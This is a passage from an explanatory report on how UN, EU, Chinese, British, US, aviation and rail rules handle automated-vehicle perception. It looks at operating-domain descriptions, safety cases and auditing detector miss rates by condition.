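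Regulation No. 185 needs a date of entry into force because the 1958 agreement gives countries six months after notification to object. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) lists 20 October as the expected date for new UN Regulations that WP.29 adopted at its session of 9 to 13 March 2026. The same interval of a little over seven months, counted from 24 June, ends around the end of January 2027. This estimate assumes the usual timetable, so a manufacturer should check the official notification.

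### Guidance on describing the ODD

GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated vehicles, is preparing a document that sets out the regulatory text alongside explanations and examples. According to the May 2026 draft's summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it explains the rules "without introducing new obligations", so an authority could use it to interpret existing duties but not to create new ones.

The guidance on safety cases covers dependencies within the ODD. In April 2026 WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that the guidance refer to links between "attributes and their respective values" rather than between "parameters". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records the reason, which is that dependencies exist between values as well as between attributes. WMG uses "attribute" for a factor such as rainfall, which the shuttle's engineers call a dimension,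 and "value" for a level such as "moderate".

This change matters for an audit because a tester needs specific values. "The speed limit depends on rain" links two factors but doesn't specify a speed or an amount of rain. "The shuttle drives at no more than 3 m/s in light rain" links two values, so a tester knows which speed to use in which rain. If a manufacturer declares a link like this, an authority could ask for the miss rate in exactly that combination, although the proposal itself doesn't require it.

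According to GlobalAutoRegs, WMG also wanted a passage on new behaviours and traffic flows to mention traffic density and types of dynamic element. Under that wording, moving the shuttle to a town with many electric scooters could matter even if the roads and weather were the same.

Countries haven't always agreed on what an ODD should contain. DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, found that every approach it compared described the fixed surroundings, typically the geometry of the road. Only some included visibility, traffic density or fixed objects that block the view. If an ODD omits visibility, the authority should ask where else the manufacturer has dealt with fog and glare.

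A January 2026 paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* indicates that the drafting group also worked on an annex for deriving scenarios and "behavioural competencies" from the ODD. A behavioural competency is something the vehicle must be able to do, such as stop for a crossing pedestrian. For the shuttle, the engineers could start from "junction, dusk, light rain", identify stopping for pedestrians as a competency needed there, and write a test-track scenario that combines the two. A table of miss rates would help them choose the scenarios most likely to expose a failure.

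#### GRVA's decision of September 2026

The guidance's text on ODD dependencies has no official standing yet. At GRVA's May 2026 session, some countries and regions wanted to finish the guidance early, while others feared that a changed timetable would disrupt national consultations. Experts settled nearly 60 change requests at a July meeting in Brussels. In September, GRVA asked its secretariat to send WP.29 a revised version, first as an informal document in November 2026 and then for possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

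Draft proposals from a second phase of work on the rules themselves are due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs lists the description of the ODD, the safety case and leading safety indicators among the phase's topics. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision and some assessments have no matching requirement.

Another topic is end-to-end driving, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Japan has proposed that the group first identify the issues and then consider special requirements, because such systems make it hard to see how the model reached a decision or to find the cause of a crash. They also complicate an audit by condition, because testers can't calculate a conventional miss rate if the model never outputs a list of pedestrians. Testers then have to measure how often the vehicle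 fails to slow down or stop in each condition.

Future rules may focus on company processes rather than results for individual models. In October 2026, the Netherlands presented an "AI management system" that would regulate how companies handle data, develop models and control changes. One of its stated advantages is that regulators wouldn't need product-specific test procedures for AI. Under such a system, an auditor could check that a company has a process for finding weak slices even if the law set no limit for them.

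### The European Union

The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry passengers within a predefined area, so it would apply to a shuttle like the one in the example. It requires the manufacturer to supply, among other things:

- a description of the ODD
- the basic performance of the system in detecting and responding to objects and events
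- the acceptance criteria and a demonstration that the system meets them
- the choice of nominal, critical and failure scenarios

The regulation's definitions link perception failures to operating conditions much more directly than its list of documents does. "Operational safety" covers hazards that result from false or missed detections, and from disturbances such as fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. "Critical scenarios" include environmental conditions such as heavy rain and "low sunlight glaring cameras". The shuttle's engineers left low sun off their first list of dimensions, and an authority could have cited that definition when asking them why.

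None of this requires the manufacturer to report miss rates by slice. The manufacturer could try to cover low sun with a few track tests. An authority that wanted stronger evidence could ask how many different people and drives support the acceptance criterion in that condition, but the regulation sets no minimum number, so the authority would have to judge whether the evidence was adequate.

The EU's definition of unreasonable risk is ambiguous in much the same way as the UN benchmark. It refers to an "overall level of risk" that is higher than with manual driving in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The word "overall" suggests that good results in dry weather can offset bad ones in rain, but "situations" suggests that they cannot. A manufacturer can prepare for either reading by reporting both the weighted total and the results for each condition.

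#### A test with the smallest pedestrian

In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a vehicle parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. It also removed a limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for this use. The new rules come closer to a perception test than the general rules do, because the manufacturer has to specify the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to.

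Testers place this object in up to eight positions on or near the vehicle's path, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and in a parking space. The vehicle must detect the object and stop, then continue once the testers remove it. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, and may also require additional test conditions and scenarios from the ODD.

These tests vary the position of the object but not the light or the weather, so an authority worried about dim car parks would have to use its power to add conditions. It should also ask how the manufacturer chose the object, since a system tested only with a standing child might still miss a crawling toddler. The tests also give little information about how often the system fails. If a vehicle stops in all eight positions, and the chance of failure is the same in each, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still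 about 31%. The tests can reveal a gross defect, but estimating a miss rate requires a table based on thousands of samples.

The amendment also requires manufacturers to make arrangements with suppliers and other organisations so that the safety management system works across all of them. A manufacturer that buys its detector could use such an arrangement to obtain the supplier's table of samples, scoring rules and discarded slices. Without these, it can't answer an authority's questions about the detector.

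### China and Great Britain

China published GB 44721:2026, a mandatory national standard, on 30 July 2026. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their ODD. New vehicle types must comply from 1 July 2027 and all types from 1 July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In January, China's representative told GRVA that the national rules build on the draft of GTR 26, with additional and more detailed provisions.

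Some of that detail covers the minimum risk manoeuvre, in which a Level 4 vehicle has to stop in a safe area, at the roadside or within its lane, depending on how severe the failure is, and switch on its hazard lights. The shuttle would need to do this when rain took it outside its ODD, and an authority could ask whether the detector can find pedestrians reliably enough on the way to the stopping place. That question goes beyond the rules on stopping, but the manufacturer can't show that the manoeuvre is safe without answering it.

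Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 followed a joint review by the law commissions. The review's report covered authorisation, safety in use and a duty of candour, according to the contents published by the Scottish Law Commission. Under the Act, a vehicle can be authorised if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances it was designed for. The government must publish a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

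The Act doesn't set a miss rate or regulate the detector separately. It matters to an audit because it creates offences for giving false safety information or withholding safety information. If the shuttle's operator applied for authorisation and left the 25% miss rate in rain at night out of its slice table, it could face a serious question about whether it had withheld safety information. Whether the omission was an offence would depend on the facts, and no court has yet decided such a case. It is safer to disclose the open defeaters along with the satisfactory results.

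### The United States and the Tesla investigation

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so no authority reviews a safety case before a vehicle goes on sale. In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft of GTR 26, including on possible conflicts with existing standards. On 31 July it opened a year-long consultation on new voluntary guidance for ADS. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance may include chapters on the safety case, testing methods and the system's capabilities. Manufacturers could choose to include an audit by condition under any of these.

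NHTSA can still investigate a suspected defect after vehicles are on the road. Its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving concerns conditions that reduce visibility. The questions the agency asked in 2024 would apply to an ADS as well as to a driver-assistance feature. The right-hand column of the table below is inference about how an audit could help.

| What NHTSA set out to assess | Audit result that would help |
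|---|---|
| Whether the software can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately | Miss rates in glare, fog and dust, and how often the vehicle recognises each condition |
| Whether similar crashes have occurred | Visibility labels for recorded crashes, with their precision and recall |
| Which updates may have changed performance in these conditions, and how Tesla assessed their effect on safety | Results for the same slices before and after each update |

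The second question is hard to answer, as NHTSA's remark about possible under-reporting suggests. A company can't count its crashes in glare if its records don't identify glare. Even with a complete count, the agency couldn't calculate a failure rate without knowing how far the vehicles drove in each condition. An audit can measure the perception model's failure rate on test data, but it can't establish whether poor detection caused a particular crash.

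By March 2026, this investigation had reached the engineering analysis stage, after which NHTSA can close the case or seek a recall. A manufacturer can also start a recall itself. European authorities can ask about low sun before they approve a vehicle, but the United States uses self-certification, and in this case NHTSA began asking after crashes had occurred.

Manufacturers must also report certain crashes involving ADS and driver-assistance systems. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years in a shorter form focused on safety-critical information. Past forms have recorded weather and lighting. These fields could help investigators choose which slices to ask about, if the shorter form keeps them.

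### Aviation and an ODD for the model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the whole system's operating conditions from the ODD of its machine-learning component. Under EASA's 2024 guidance, applicants define the component's ODD as a set of parameters and trace these to the system's operating conditions. They must also show that the training and test data are complete and representative with respect to this ODD. Road rules usually apply the term ODD to the vehicle, so readers have to check whether a document is referring to the component or the whole system.

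This approach fits an audit by condition much better than a purely system-level safety case does. A model that finds runways might have an ODD defined by the aircraft's distance and angles, image brightness and haze. An authority could ask how many test images fall in each part of that ODD and how often the model fails there. This request would follow from the duty to show that the data are representative, although EASA's guidance lets the applicant choose the size of the parts and the acceptable error rate.

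The choice of parameters remains a weak point. If an applicant defined its ODD only by position and angles, as with the runway monitor that Dario and colleagues tested, its data could fully represent that ODD and still contain hardly any fog. An authority should therefore ask for the hazard analysis behind the parameters before it looks at coverage.

EASA's guidance isn't law. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. Until binding rules apply, an applicant has to agree with EASA on how to show that a particular system is safe, and the guidance is the obvious starting point.

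### Rail

European rail law requires a company that makes a significant change to the railway to identify the hazards, evaluate the risks and have an independent body assess the work. It has no special test for perception models. If a railway used a camera and a detector instead of a driver to watch the track, the assessment body could use its own judgement to ask for miss rates by condition as part of the evidence on risk.

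The German research project safe.trAIn studied how to provide such evidence for driverless regional trains. The Fraunhofer method came out of this project, which is why its experiments include RailSem19. The project could not approve trains, and its results don't bind manufacturers or authorities. An assessor might accept its methods if the labels and data are good enough, but the RailSem19 results fall well short of that standard.

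A railway audit also needs different dimensions from a shuttle's. A train travelling at 100 km/h that brakes at 1 m/s² takes about 390 metres to stop. At that distance, an adult is only about four pixels tall in an image from the typical camera described earlier. An assessor should ask for miss rates by distance, with the camera and lens the train will use, before asking about rain or clothing. A street dataset that stops at 30 metres can't provide miss rates at that stopping distance, however many weather conditions it covers.
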